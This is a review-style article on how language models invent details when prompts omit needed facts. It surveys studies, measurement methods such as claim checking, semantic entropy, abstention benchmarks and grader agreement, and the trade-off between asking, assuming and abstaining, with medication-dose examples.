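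Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested how models respond when a detail in the prompt is false. They wrote 270 impossible programming requests and 91 similar ones that were possible. One impossible request named a JavaScript package, dotenv-vault-lite, that does not exist. Sixteen of the 17 open models in the study wrote code for it anyway. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Someone who ran that command could install malware, because attackers can register package names that models invent.

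Across all the impossible requests, 54% of responses contained invented or impossible content, compared with 5% for the solvable ones. The solvable requests were small edits of impossible ones and about as detailed, so the amount of detail can't explain the gap. A more realistic name didn't reduce errors either. Models treated a misspelled version of a real package as real 14% of the time, but did so 94% of the time for a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package.

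In this study, the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in whether a response was a hallucination, while the choice of model explained 15%. The prompts asked for different things, from a misspelled package to an algorithm that would break a mathematical law, so the 34% includes differences in how easy each problem was to spot. It therefore doesn't show that careful wording matters twice as much as a better model. Prompt choice would probably explain less of the variation in a test set made up entirely of fictional JavaScript packages. None of the prompts was general in the sense of leaving out a fact.

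The study's evidence on wording itself comes from the phrases that framed each request. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on only 43% of those in which the user was learning the language. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a request presented as routine work sounds as if someone has already approved it. Each request appeared with only one framing, so the two groups contained different tasks, but the ranking of the framings held after adjustment for request type. The size of the gap is uncertain because one group had only 23 requests and the other 32.

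In *Tone Matters* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues kept the missing fact the same and changed only the wording of the prompt. They generated 600 images that each lacked a detail, such as a clock without hands or an access card with illegible text. They asked three small open models about each image with five prompts, ranging from a neutral question to a hostile order that forbade refusal. Every model invented less at some of the higher levels of pressure than at lower ones.

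In Hong and colleagues' access card example, the model declined the neutral question. When the fourth prompt required an answer in a fixed format, the model produced a complete card number. It declined again when the fifth prompt used hostile language. They think hostile language triggers refusals learned in safety training, while a strict format does not. The fourth prompt was more specific than the first only about the form of the answer, and it gave the model no information about the card number.

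*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) complicates that explanation with a larger version of the test, using 800 images and nine open models. Under the most hostile prompt, most of the models invented a time for nearly every unreadable clock, so hostility does not reliably make a model refuse. Several models almost never claimed to see an absent object but readily made up text or times, so a model's resistance to inventing one kind of missing fact is a poor guide to its resistance to inventing another.

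A prompt's format can also let the model mark information as missing. Two of the prompts for clinical notes told the model not to add anything that the transcript didn't mention, and to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where nothing applied. The later one dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death", used a more detailed template, and told the model to mark the status of a medical problem as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. With only 25 notes per prompt, the drop in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. The drop in omissions is more convincing, but Asgari and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

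## How unsupported completions are measured

A trivia answer is easy to score against an answer key, but a prompt like "Describe a patient with sarcoidosis" has no single right answer. A grader who compared a completion with one reference vignette would mark it down for giving the patient a different age. Researchers have developed several methods that avoid this problem, but they measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

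### Checking claims one at a time

The best-known method checks each claim in a completion against a trusted source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three models for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. Other annotators then looked for each fact in Wikipedia. A completion's score is the share of its facts that the source supports:

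f(y) = (1/|A_y|) · Σ_{a ∈ A_y} 1[C supports a]

Here y is the completion, A_y is its list of facts, and C is the source. 1[C supports a] equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so abstaining doesn't lower it. ChatGPT's score of 58% is now only of historical interest, but there is still reason to split sentences into facts, because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of ChatGPT's did.

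The result depends heavily on what counts as support. Suppose a model answers the sarcoidosis prompt with this vignette, in which the last sentence is false: "A 34-year-old woman with sarcoidosis has had a dry cough for six weeks. An X-ray shows swollen lymph nodes in her chest, a common sign of the disease. Sarcoidosis never affects the eyes."

| Claim | Does the prompt support it? | Does the prompt or medical knowledge support it? | Is it free of contradiction with either? |
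|---|---|---|---|
| She has sarcoidosis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She is 34 | No | No | Yes |
| She is a woman | No | No | Yes |
| She has a dry cough | No | No | Yes |
| The cough has lasted six weeks | No | No | Yes |
| Her X-ray shows swollen lymph nodes | No | No | Yes |
| Swollen lymph nodes are a common sign | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sarcoidosis never affects the eyes | No | No | No |
| Share of claims that fail | 88% | 75% | 13% |

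If the user wanted an invented patient, only the two general claims about the disease need checking. One of them is wrong, so the rate is 50%. All four rates are correct under their own rules, so a published rate means little without the rule used to calculate it.

Existing scoring systems differ in this way. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports that VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, extracts only verifiable claims. It would probably skip the details about the woman. Raters for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, mark a claim true unless evidence clearly contradicts it. Every detail about her would count as true under that rule. SAFE, another successor to FActScore, discards the claims it judges irrelevant and searches the web for each of the rest. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an objection that SAFE also discards many checkable claims.

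Models are good at splitting text into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 automatically extracted claims. Only one misstated the original text, and another 13 were hard to interpret without their context. But separating claims hides errors in how they fit together. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), a paragraph about "Dick Hanley", an ambiguous name, scored 100% because Wikipedia supported each fact, although the paragraph as a whole was misleading. Similarly, the claims that a headache began four hours ago and that it kept the patient awake all week could each pass alone, even though they contradict each other.

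A completion can also score well by leaving things out. Some researchers therefore add recall, which measures how many of the expected facts appear. In an example from *FactReasoner* (2025), an answer makes 14 claims, 6 of them supported, and a good answer should have 7 supported claims. Precision is 6/14, or 0.43, and recall is 6/7, or 0.86. The combined score, 2PR/(P + R), is 0.57. Recall is hard to define for a vignette because there is no agreed list of facts it should include.

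Omissions can still be the more serious problem. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put 2,075 mental-health questions to Llama 3.3 and found hallucinations in 6.5% of the replies and omissions of important content in 13.2%. For questions about crisis and suicide, 4.3% of the replies had hallucinations and 36.2% had omissions. A score based only on false claims would have made the crisis replies look better than average.

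In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 5,543 question-answer pairs, each based on a textbook passage. Medically trained annotators compared each pair with its passage and judged 1,090 (19.7%) to be hallucinated. The definition of hallucination also covered irrelevant content and departures from the instructions, so the share of unsupported answers was probably lower. The annotators gave 98.8% of the pairs the top rating for relevance to general practice, so a high relevance rating did little to rule out error.

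Software can do some of this checking when a source exists. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal values as it read a source followed by a continuation. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.99 on news stories with an invented detail. On short stories whose last sentence contradicted the rest, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut, the score was 0.70 with the open model Gemma 2 9B and 0.84 with the larger Gemma 2 27B. With the sarcoidosis prompt as the source, even a perfect detector would flag nearly the whole vignette, which would be little help to a teacher who asked for an invented patient.

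### Counting details over many runs

Researchers generate many vignettes and compare how often a detail appears in them with a published figure, as Zack and colleagues did with GPT-4. This can reveal patterns that a single vignette can't show. In OLMo's vignettes, 98% of sarcoidosis patients were women, compared with about 64% in reality, a gap of 34 points.

The number of runs determines how small a gap the method can detect. If a detail appears with probability p, the 95% margin of error after n independent runs is about

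1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that matched the real 64%, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points after 10 runs, 9 after 100 and 3 after 1,000. A hundred runs are therefore more than enough to detect OLMo's 34-point gap but too few to detect a 5-point one. Rare details need more runs. A detail that appears in 1% of vignettes has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 runs.

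Repeating one prompt also gives less information than the number of runs suggests, because each wording may have its own default. If a study runs each of its prompts m times, for n runs in total, its effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If ρ is 0.05, then 1,000 runs split over ten prompts are worth only about 168 independent ones. Split over 100 prompts, they are worth about 690. New wordings therefore add more than repeats do. Studies of many diseases also need to allow for chance findings. A model that matched reality perfectly would still have a 60% chance of failing at least one of 18 independent tests at the usual 5% level.

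This method can't show whether a single completion is unsupported. A model that made exactly 64% of its sarcoidosis patients women would get a perfect result even though it invented every patient's gender. The method also needs reliable real-world figures, which exist for gender and race but not for most details in a vignette, such as the patient's job or how long the cough has lasted.

### Measuring agreement between answers

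Researchers can also compare repeated runs with each other, since a model that lacks a fact often guesses differently each time. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) sets out the usual steps. A researcher samples several answers and uses a second model to group those with the same meaning, so that "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as one. The semantic entropy is then

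SE = −Σ p(c_i) · log p(c_i)

where p(c_i) is the share of the probability in group i. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and highest when they are spread evenly over the groups. For the antibiotic prompt, with probabilities of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, it is 1.34 (using natural logarithms). The maximum for four groups is 1.39, so the method correctly signals that "a urinary infection" is a guess.

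Semantic entropy measures only how concentrated a model's answers are, so it fails when the model has a strong default. Suppose a doctor asks for the gender of a real patient with sarcoidosis, and the model assigns a 98% probability to "woman". The semantic entropy is 0.10. There is also an 82% chance that ten samples will all be "woman" (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), in which case the estimate is exactly zero. A model that matched the real proportion of women among patients, 64%, would score 0.65. Neither model has any information about this patient's gender, but the more biased one looks more certain.

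The same failure shows up with factual questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a small Llama model and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%, and more than 68% of the errors persisted over ten new samples. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Agreement between samples scored only 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is guessing. The study deliberately selected the hardest cases for this method, but strong defaults are likely to be cases of this kind.

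Combining signals can improve detection. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.60, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.82. Those features included how stable the answer was when the question was reworded, which might expose some defaults that change with the wording.

Semantic entropy has the opposite problem with whole vignettes. No two vignettes mean quite the same thing, so ten runs form ten groups and the score is always at its maximum, log 10 (2.30). Chakrabarti avoided this by scoring one claim at a time. He drew 25 new answers, sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and calculated the entropy over those three groups. This method would probably flag "six weeks" in the sarcoidosis vignette and pass "she is a woman", although the prompt supports neither.

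### Taking information away

Testers can check whether an answer relies on an image, such as a scan, by asking the same question with and without it and comparing the replies. B-Clean applies this idea by discarding test questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues also suggest comparing the full distribution of replies with and without the image, because a system whose replies don't shift is not relying on it.

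The effect of removing a detail from a prompt can be measured by adding up the sizes of the changes in each answer's probability and halving the total. Removing "painful urination" from the antibiotic prompt gives a shift of 54 percentage points, while removing an irrelevant detail should give a shift close to zero. This measure is better than comparing single replies, because two runs of the same antibiotic prompt would name the same infection only 27.5% of the time, even with nothing removed.

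Word overlap is a rougher measure. Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled a reply a mirage if it closely matched the wording of the reply the model gave without the image and expressed no uncertainty. But two radiology reports can share almost every word and differ only in whether there is "a" nodule or "no" nodule.

The same approach works with text. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or imaging, from patient cases and measured how much diagnostic accuracy fell. This shows which missing information matters most, but accuracy can stay high when a model guesses correctly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that, across three sets of clinical cases, a model answered 58% to 69% of multiple-choice questions correctly with limited information, compared with 86% to 91% with full information. The model could probably guess many of the answers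 from the options.

Those options also affect whether a model can decline. When *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data from scientific tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 still chose the expected answer in 85% of runs. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the model chose it in 59% of runs and the expected answer in 37%. It never chose the new option when the data were present. Without that option, the test would have made the model look much less sensitive to missing evidence than it was.

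This method only works if the prompt contains something to remove, and the sarcoidosis prompt contains little more than the name of a disease. A tester can instead add a fact, as Vohra did by stating a patient's age and race, and see which other details change. But a changed answer isn't necessarily supported. A model might describe a scan accurately when given one, then invent a different finding when the scan is missing.

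### Counting questions and abstentions

A more direct test leaves out a necessary fact and counts how often the model asks for it, hedges or abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 sets of questions. They made some of these sets by deleting everything but the final question from mathematics and science problems. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing patient information. Two models with extra training in reasoning had 24% lower recall on average than the models they were built from. All the models are from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are out of date.

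Recent models can do far better, at least when the test lets them abstain. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about satellite images, accepts "insufficient evidence" in every answer field. On questions without sufficient evidence, ten current models each chose that answer in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 chose it in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in five. These were not medical questions, and chat users rarely offer "insufficient evidence" as an option.

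Recall alone would give a perfect score to a model that abstained on everything, so the test also needs answerable questions. On 41 answerable questions that needed a map, each asked three times, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 72 of 123 runs and got 50 of its 51 answers right. GPT-6 Sol abstained in only 10 runs, with 88 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Sol scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty. Astra scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the credit for a right one, which might be reasonable for questions about medical doses but not for trivia.

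Paired questions make this trade-off easier to see. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two versions of each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Abstaining is an error in the first version and the only correct response in the second. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) pairs school mathematics problems with versions that lack necessary information. These incomplete problems are closer to the question about the dog's prednisone.

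OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on health conversations, and graders score the replies against criteria written by physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). One of the test's seven themes, context seeking, covers conversations in which the model needs more information from the user. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 22.9 out of 100 for this theme on the harder version of the test. A version with further medical training, which included examples of clinical questioning, scored 47.3. Graders also give points for other qualities in the reply, so these scores aren't the percentages of conversations in which the models asked a question.

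Closed models have improved as well. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared replies from several models with replies by other physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than the older models or the physicians to fail to ask for needed context. On HealthBench's mental-health conversations, the top five models in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored between 61% and 63%. That score covers the whole reply, so it doesn't separately measure how well the models ask for missing facts.

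Asking more often is not always better. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patient cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the record. The models could diagnose the patient, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician, and the prompt did not indicate how much of the record was hidden. Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the record, and still asked in 50% when it had the whole record. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases with either 75% or 100% of the record. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. The study has a correct diagnosis for each case but no correct action, so it can't determine which model had the better policy.

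### How reliable the graders are

Most of these methods need someone to judge each reply, and that judge is often another model. Researchers usually report its agreement with people as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers to factual questions, marking an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false claim. The kappa for agreement between two people was 0.81. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to check whether a short reference answer supported each reply, its kappa with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the replies. When they told it to look for false claims and accept correct additions,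 kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. For 300 answers by a Mistral model, the new instruction cut false alarms from 144 to 40 but raised missed hallucinations from none to 17.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of about 0.7 under both instructions, so graders can interpret the same wording differently. GPT-5.4 scored low under the first instruction because it was applying a different standard from the people, which doesn't make it a bad grader. The study also shows that a test meant to find false claims can easily count true additions as hallucinations.

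Agreement between human annotators is also hard to interpret when one label is rare. Colelough and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.92 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for their annotators' judgements of validity. The annotators disagreed on only 69 of 1,679 pairs of judgements (about 4%). With 4% disagreement, kappa is 0.92 if two annotators each mark half the items as invalid, but 0.31 if each marks only 3%, because they would then agree 94% of the time by chance. Colelough and colleagues prefer the higher value and attribute the lower one to the skewed labels. The lower value seems more informative here, because it reflects how poorly the annotators agree on which few items are invalid.

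Human checking is also slow. The annotators spent about two minutes per judgement, so one judgement on each of 1,000 vignettes would take about 34 hours, and checking every claim would take longer. Researchers therefore use automatic judges, but these can shift the scores. The judge for AbstentionBench matched human labels 88% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, a model that never abstained would appear to abstain 12% of the time, and a true 10-point difference between models would shrink to 7.6 points. The near-zero score on MediQ is well below 12%, which shows that the judge's errors were not spread so evenly.

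For HealthBench, researchers measure a grader's agreement with physicians by calculating F1 separately for criteria the reply met and criteria it did not, then averaging the two. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated this check for the usual grader, GPT-4.1, and got 0.71, close to OpenAI's original result. At that score, the grader and physicians still disagree a good deal on individual criteria, though comparisons between models may be more reliable. *MedPsy* (2026) found that stricter graders lowered the scores of five medical models but did not change their ranking.

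Graders also need good criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, compared the 1,135 criteria in a newer version, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. After setting aside 150 non-clinical criteria, such as those about formatting or context seeking, it found that the guidelines supported about 89% of the rest. Guidelines don't always cover when a model should ask for more information, so that part of the score relies more on physicians' judgement.

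### Which measurements to combine

The right combination depends on whether the user wants invention and whether there is a real patient to check against.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Are the medical facts in an invented vignette right? | Check general claims against a medical source, and the patient's details only for consistency |
| Does a set of vignettes resemble real patients? | Count details over hundreds of runs and many wordings, and compare them with real frequencies |
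| Is a description of a real patient safe to use? | Check each claim against the patient's record, and look for omissions |
| Does a model use the scan? | Compare replies with the right scan, the wrong scan and no scan, and allow it to decline |
| Does a model notice a missing fact? | Pair prompts with and without the fact, and count questions and abstentions for both |

Semantic entropy is not in the table because it can't show that a claim is supported. High entropy is a useful warning when a question should have one answer, but entropy may be low only because the model has a strong default answer.

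In a paired test based on the dog's prednisone example, a tester could ask for the dose 100 times without the dog's weight and 100 times with it, using several wordings. The tester would then report how often the model gives a definite dose without the weight and how often it fails to give the right dose with it. Even if the model never gives a dose without the weight in 100 independent runs, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, thousands of owners asking the same question could receive dozens of invented doses.

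## What a model can do instead of inventing

The prednisone test counts invented doses, but developers also have to decide what a model should write instead. Suppose a user asks, "What dose of ibuprofen is safe?" The wording is clear and the dosing rules are public, but the answer depends on who will take the drug. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) call this patient-context ambiguity in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*. In their example, a user asks what to take for a headache, and the right answer changes if the patient is pregnant, has liver disease or takes an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting). All three also matter for ibuprofen.

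### Five replies to one question

| Reply | Example | Cost to the user | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | "Who is it for, and does that person have any health conditions or take other medicines?" | Another message, and the user may not know the answer | A wrong dose could do harm and the user probably knows the fact |
| Answer for each possibility | "A healthy adult can follow the packet. A child's dose depends on weight. Anyone who is pregnant or takes an anticoagulant should ask a pharmacist first." | More to read, and the user has to pick the right case | There are only a few cases |
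| Stay at the level the prompt supports | "The safe dose depends on age, weight, other medicines and some health conditions." | No dose | The user wants to know how dosing works |
| State an assumption | "Assuming you're a healthy adult who takes no other medicines, the dose on the packet is safe." | Possible harm if the assumption is wrong and the user misses it | One case is far more likely and mistakes are cheap |
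| Abstain | "I can't recommend a dose without knowing more. A pharmacist can." | No dose, and a delay | The user can't supply the fact, or the case needs a professional |

Asking the user a question is the only reply that gives the model a new fact. A model can also combine replies, for example by giving the dose for a healthy adult and then asking whether the user has any of a few medical conditions.

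Answering separately for each possibility soon becomes unwieldy. Whether a patient is pregnant, has liver disease, or takes anticoagulants gives eight combinations, and ten yes-or-no facts would give 1,024. Sometimes a single formula covers every case, as "5 mg per kilogram" does for a dog of any weight.

Of the five alternatives, stating an assumption is the closest to inventing, since the user may get the same dose either way. But the user can see and correct a stated assumption, unless they skim the reply or software copies only the dose into a record.

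People often prefer acting on an assumption to asking what was meant. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people seldom asked for clarification when wording was ambiguous. When they did ask, it was mostly after acting, to check whether they had done the right thing. Acting first makes sense when a mistake is easy to undo, but not when it could cause an overdose.

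### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when the expected gain from knowing the missing fact z exceeds the cost of the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the gain from a question q as

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(y) − V₀

V₀ is the expected value of the best reply the model can give now. V(y) is the value of the best reply after the user answers y, and p(y) is the probability of that answer. If asking each question reduces the value to the user by c, the model should ask only when VoI(q) is greater than c.

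Suppose the model can either recommend the ibuprofen dose on the packet or send the user to a pharmacist. Recommending the dose scores 10 points if it is safe for the user and −100 if it is harmful, while sending any user to the pharmacist scores 5. If the packet dose would harm 5% of the people who ask, recommending it to everyone scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points on average. If the model doesn't ask the user any questions first, its best reply is therefore to send them to the pharmacist.

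If the model asks about risky conditions and gets a true answer, 95% of users get a safe dose and 5% go to the pharmacist. The expected score is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75 points. This is a gain of 4.75 points, so asking is clearly better even after subtracting 1 point for the question.

If the packet dose would harm only one person in a thousand, recommending it is worth 9.89 points, and asking first adds only about 0.1. In that case, the model should answer and state its assumption. Asking about the user's job gains nothing if no answer would change the reply, however uncertain the model is about the job.

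The rule depends on the model's probabilities. If the true risk is 5% but the model puts it at 0.1%, it will skip a question worth 4.75 points. Strong default details are a problem because a model that is nearly certain of a fact assigns little value to checking it.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model reported enough confidence, and simply telling the model to ask when needed. As the fixed number of questions increased, the score rose at first, then fell once the penalty for further questions outweighed what they added.

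In one series of tests with Gemini, the rule scored 5.01 when the penalty for asking questions was moderate, against 3.65 for the best alternative. This is a good result because the researchers had given the alternatives an advantage by picking their best settings after seeing the scores. But at the highest penalty, the rule scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals in a guessing game.

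Nobody has a good measure of c, the annoyance and effort that a question causes. *Value of Information* uses the same value of c for every question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to work within the effort users choose to spend. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's questions as a similar balance between uncertainty and cost, so the rule may be close to what users expect from each other.

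### Finding the missing fact with a knowledge graph

The rule can compare questions, but it needs a separate source to propose them. Abbasian and colleagues use a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the links between them. In their diagnosis task, the graph links diseases to symptoms. Their system sits between the patient and the model that writes the final answer.

A language model picks out the symptoms in the patient's message, and the system looks them up in the graph. The graph returns up to eight diagnoses that fit, which the system weights equally. The language model can then suggest extra search terms once, but the system uses only those that match something in the graph.

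Next, the system chooses the symptom whose presence or absence would most reduce its uncertainty, measured as entropy. Eight equally weighted diagnoses have an entropy of 3 bits. Asking about a symptom that four of them share removes 1 bit, because either answer halves the list. Asking about a symptom that only one has removes about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no, which leaves seven diagnoses.

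The language model turns the chosen symptom into a question. If the patient says yes, the system drops every diagnosis without that symptom, and if the patient says no, it drops every diagnosis that includes it. This rule is harsh because real patients often lack some typical symptoms of their disease.

The system repeats these steps until one diagnosis remains, no question would help, or it has asked five questions. It then passes the original message, the patient's answers and the evidence from the graph to the final model. If it can't settle on a diagnosis or a family of related ones, it abstains, which it did in 35 of 1,034 cases.

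Those cases came from simulated patient records with about half of the symptoms removed. Five final models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered in three ways: directly from the incomplete message, after rephrasing it, and after the system had asked its questions. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right, averaged over the five models.

| Required match | Direct | Rephrased | After questions |
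|---|---|---|---|
| Broad disease category | 79.1% | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Group in a standard disease classification | 35.4% | 34.3% | 79.5% |
| Exact name | 3.5% | 4.9% | 66.0% |

The last row exaggerates the benefit of asking questions. A program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, more than any model scored without the questions, so part of the difficulty was producing the expected wording. The system also gave the final models evidence from the graph along with the patient's answers. All five models then listed the right diagnosis in their top five in 90.6% to 90.9% of cases. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly unless they were mostly repeating the system's list. A fairer comparison would give the models the initial list from the graph without the patient's answers.

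The second task used 487 questions about whether a food was suitable for someone whose health condition, such as diabetes, wasn't mentioned. The system asked about conditions that might make the food risky. Accuracy was 86% to 92% when it asked first, compared with 81% to 90% for direct answers.

According to the methods section, the direct prompts already stated the patient's condition, although the abstract describes a comparison with direct answers to incomplete questions. The result therefore suggests that a system can recover the condition by asking and do about as well as a model that had it from the start, but it can't show that asking beats guessing. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 6 of the 186 unsafe foods with the system and 42 with direct prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 26 with the system and 5 with direct prompts.

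In both tasks, a simulated patient answered every question correctly. Real patients may misunderstand a question or not know whether they are dehydrated. Abbasian and colleagues suggest that a later version could look up such facts in medical records or data from wearable devices before asking the patient.

*CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a detailed knowledge graph, which few subjects have. Several models answer the user's question, and the method groups their answers by meaning. It then simulates a reply to each possible clarifying question and picks the question that makes the answers agree most. This may fail when the models share a default assumption, because their answers would already agree without a clarifying question.

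### Locating the words that cause uncertainty

Another approach is to show users which part of their prompt to clarify. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the ambiguous phrases, and the shared result is the uncertainty that disappears when the user clarifies all of them.

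In one example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. One language model finds the two ambiguous phrases and writes out the possible readings of each. A second model answers the question several times under each of the four combinations of readings, and a third groups the answers by meaning.

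Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. Without clarification, "yes" has a probability of 25%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the user clarifies only the man, the average entropy falls by 0.31 bits to 0.5. Clarifying the bank as well removes the remaining 0.5 bits. By symmetry, clarifying either phrase removes 0.31 bits if it is done first and 0.5 if it is done second. Each phrase's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, about 0.41 bits.

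The two values add up to the full 0.81 bits. Measuring what each phrase contributes once the other is already clear would be simpler, but it gives 0.5 bits each, or 1 bit in total, which is more than the original uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the total separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, the total ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one 66% of the time, compared with 57% for semantic entropy. On a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, it did so 78% of the time.

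The benefit for rewriting questions was small. When a language model playing the user revised the most uncertain AmbigQA questions with this guidance, entropy fell by about 10% and the revisions changed 5.5 words on average. When semantic entropy guided the revisions instead, entropy fell by about 9% and the revisions changed about 6.5 words.

The method seems more useful in conversation. In a simulated medical interview, it flagged the phrase "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether there was any blood in it. But the method can only flag phrases that are present, and no word in "What dose of ibuprofen is safe?" refers to the user's liver. It could flag "safe" at most, and the user would still have to work out what was missing.

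### Whether models know what to ask and when

Models can also choose their own questions without a graph or a special method. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models do this on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of the problems, the researchers knew exactly which missing facts would settle the answer, so they could score a model's questions separately from its final answer.

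The models almost always noticed that something was missing. On logic problems, they rated an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6% of the time. The prompt asked how many facts were missing, which made the gap easier to notice than in an ordinary chat. But the models tended to underestimate how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

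The models were worse at choosing what to ask. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of the problems with two missing, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the logic problems when given all the missing values, so they had failed because they hadn't gathered the facts, not because they couldn't reason with them.

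For 12 of 14 models, asking a poor question and then a good one led to enough information almost as often as asking a good question first, with a gap of at most five percentage points. Stopping too early was a bigger problem than starting with a poor question. A model that asks only about age before giving an ibuprofen dose has asked a sensible question, but it may have missed that the patient takes an anticoagulant.

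The order of the questions also mattered on problems from clinical guidelines. A doctor seeing a patient with pelvic pain needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination. Models that asked in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often, even when they eventually collected every fact.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to make models keep asking questions. The method removes facts from a complete question and puts them on a hidden checklist. A simulated user reveals these facts when asked, and the model gives its final answer once the conversation has covered every item. A checklist like this could stop a model from recommending a dose after only one question, but someone has to know in advance what belongs on it.

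### Asking too much

A model that always asks is also a poor assistant. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had one particular meaning in mind. The user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions, and told the model to use its best judgment when a question was irrelevant. The table shows averages per conversation on AmbigQA, except for the last two rows.

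| | No instruction | Told to clarify | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Final accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
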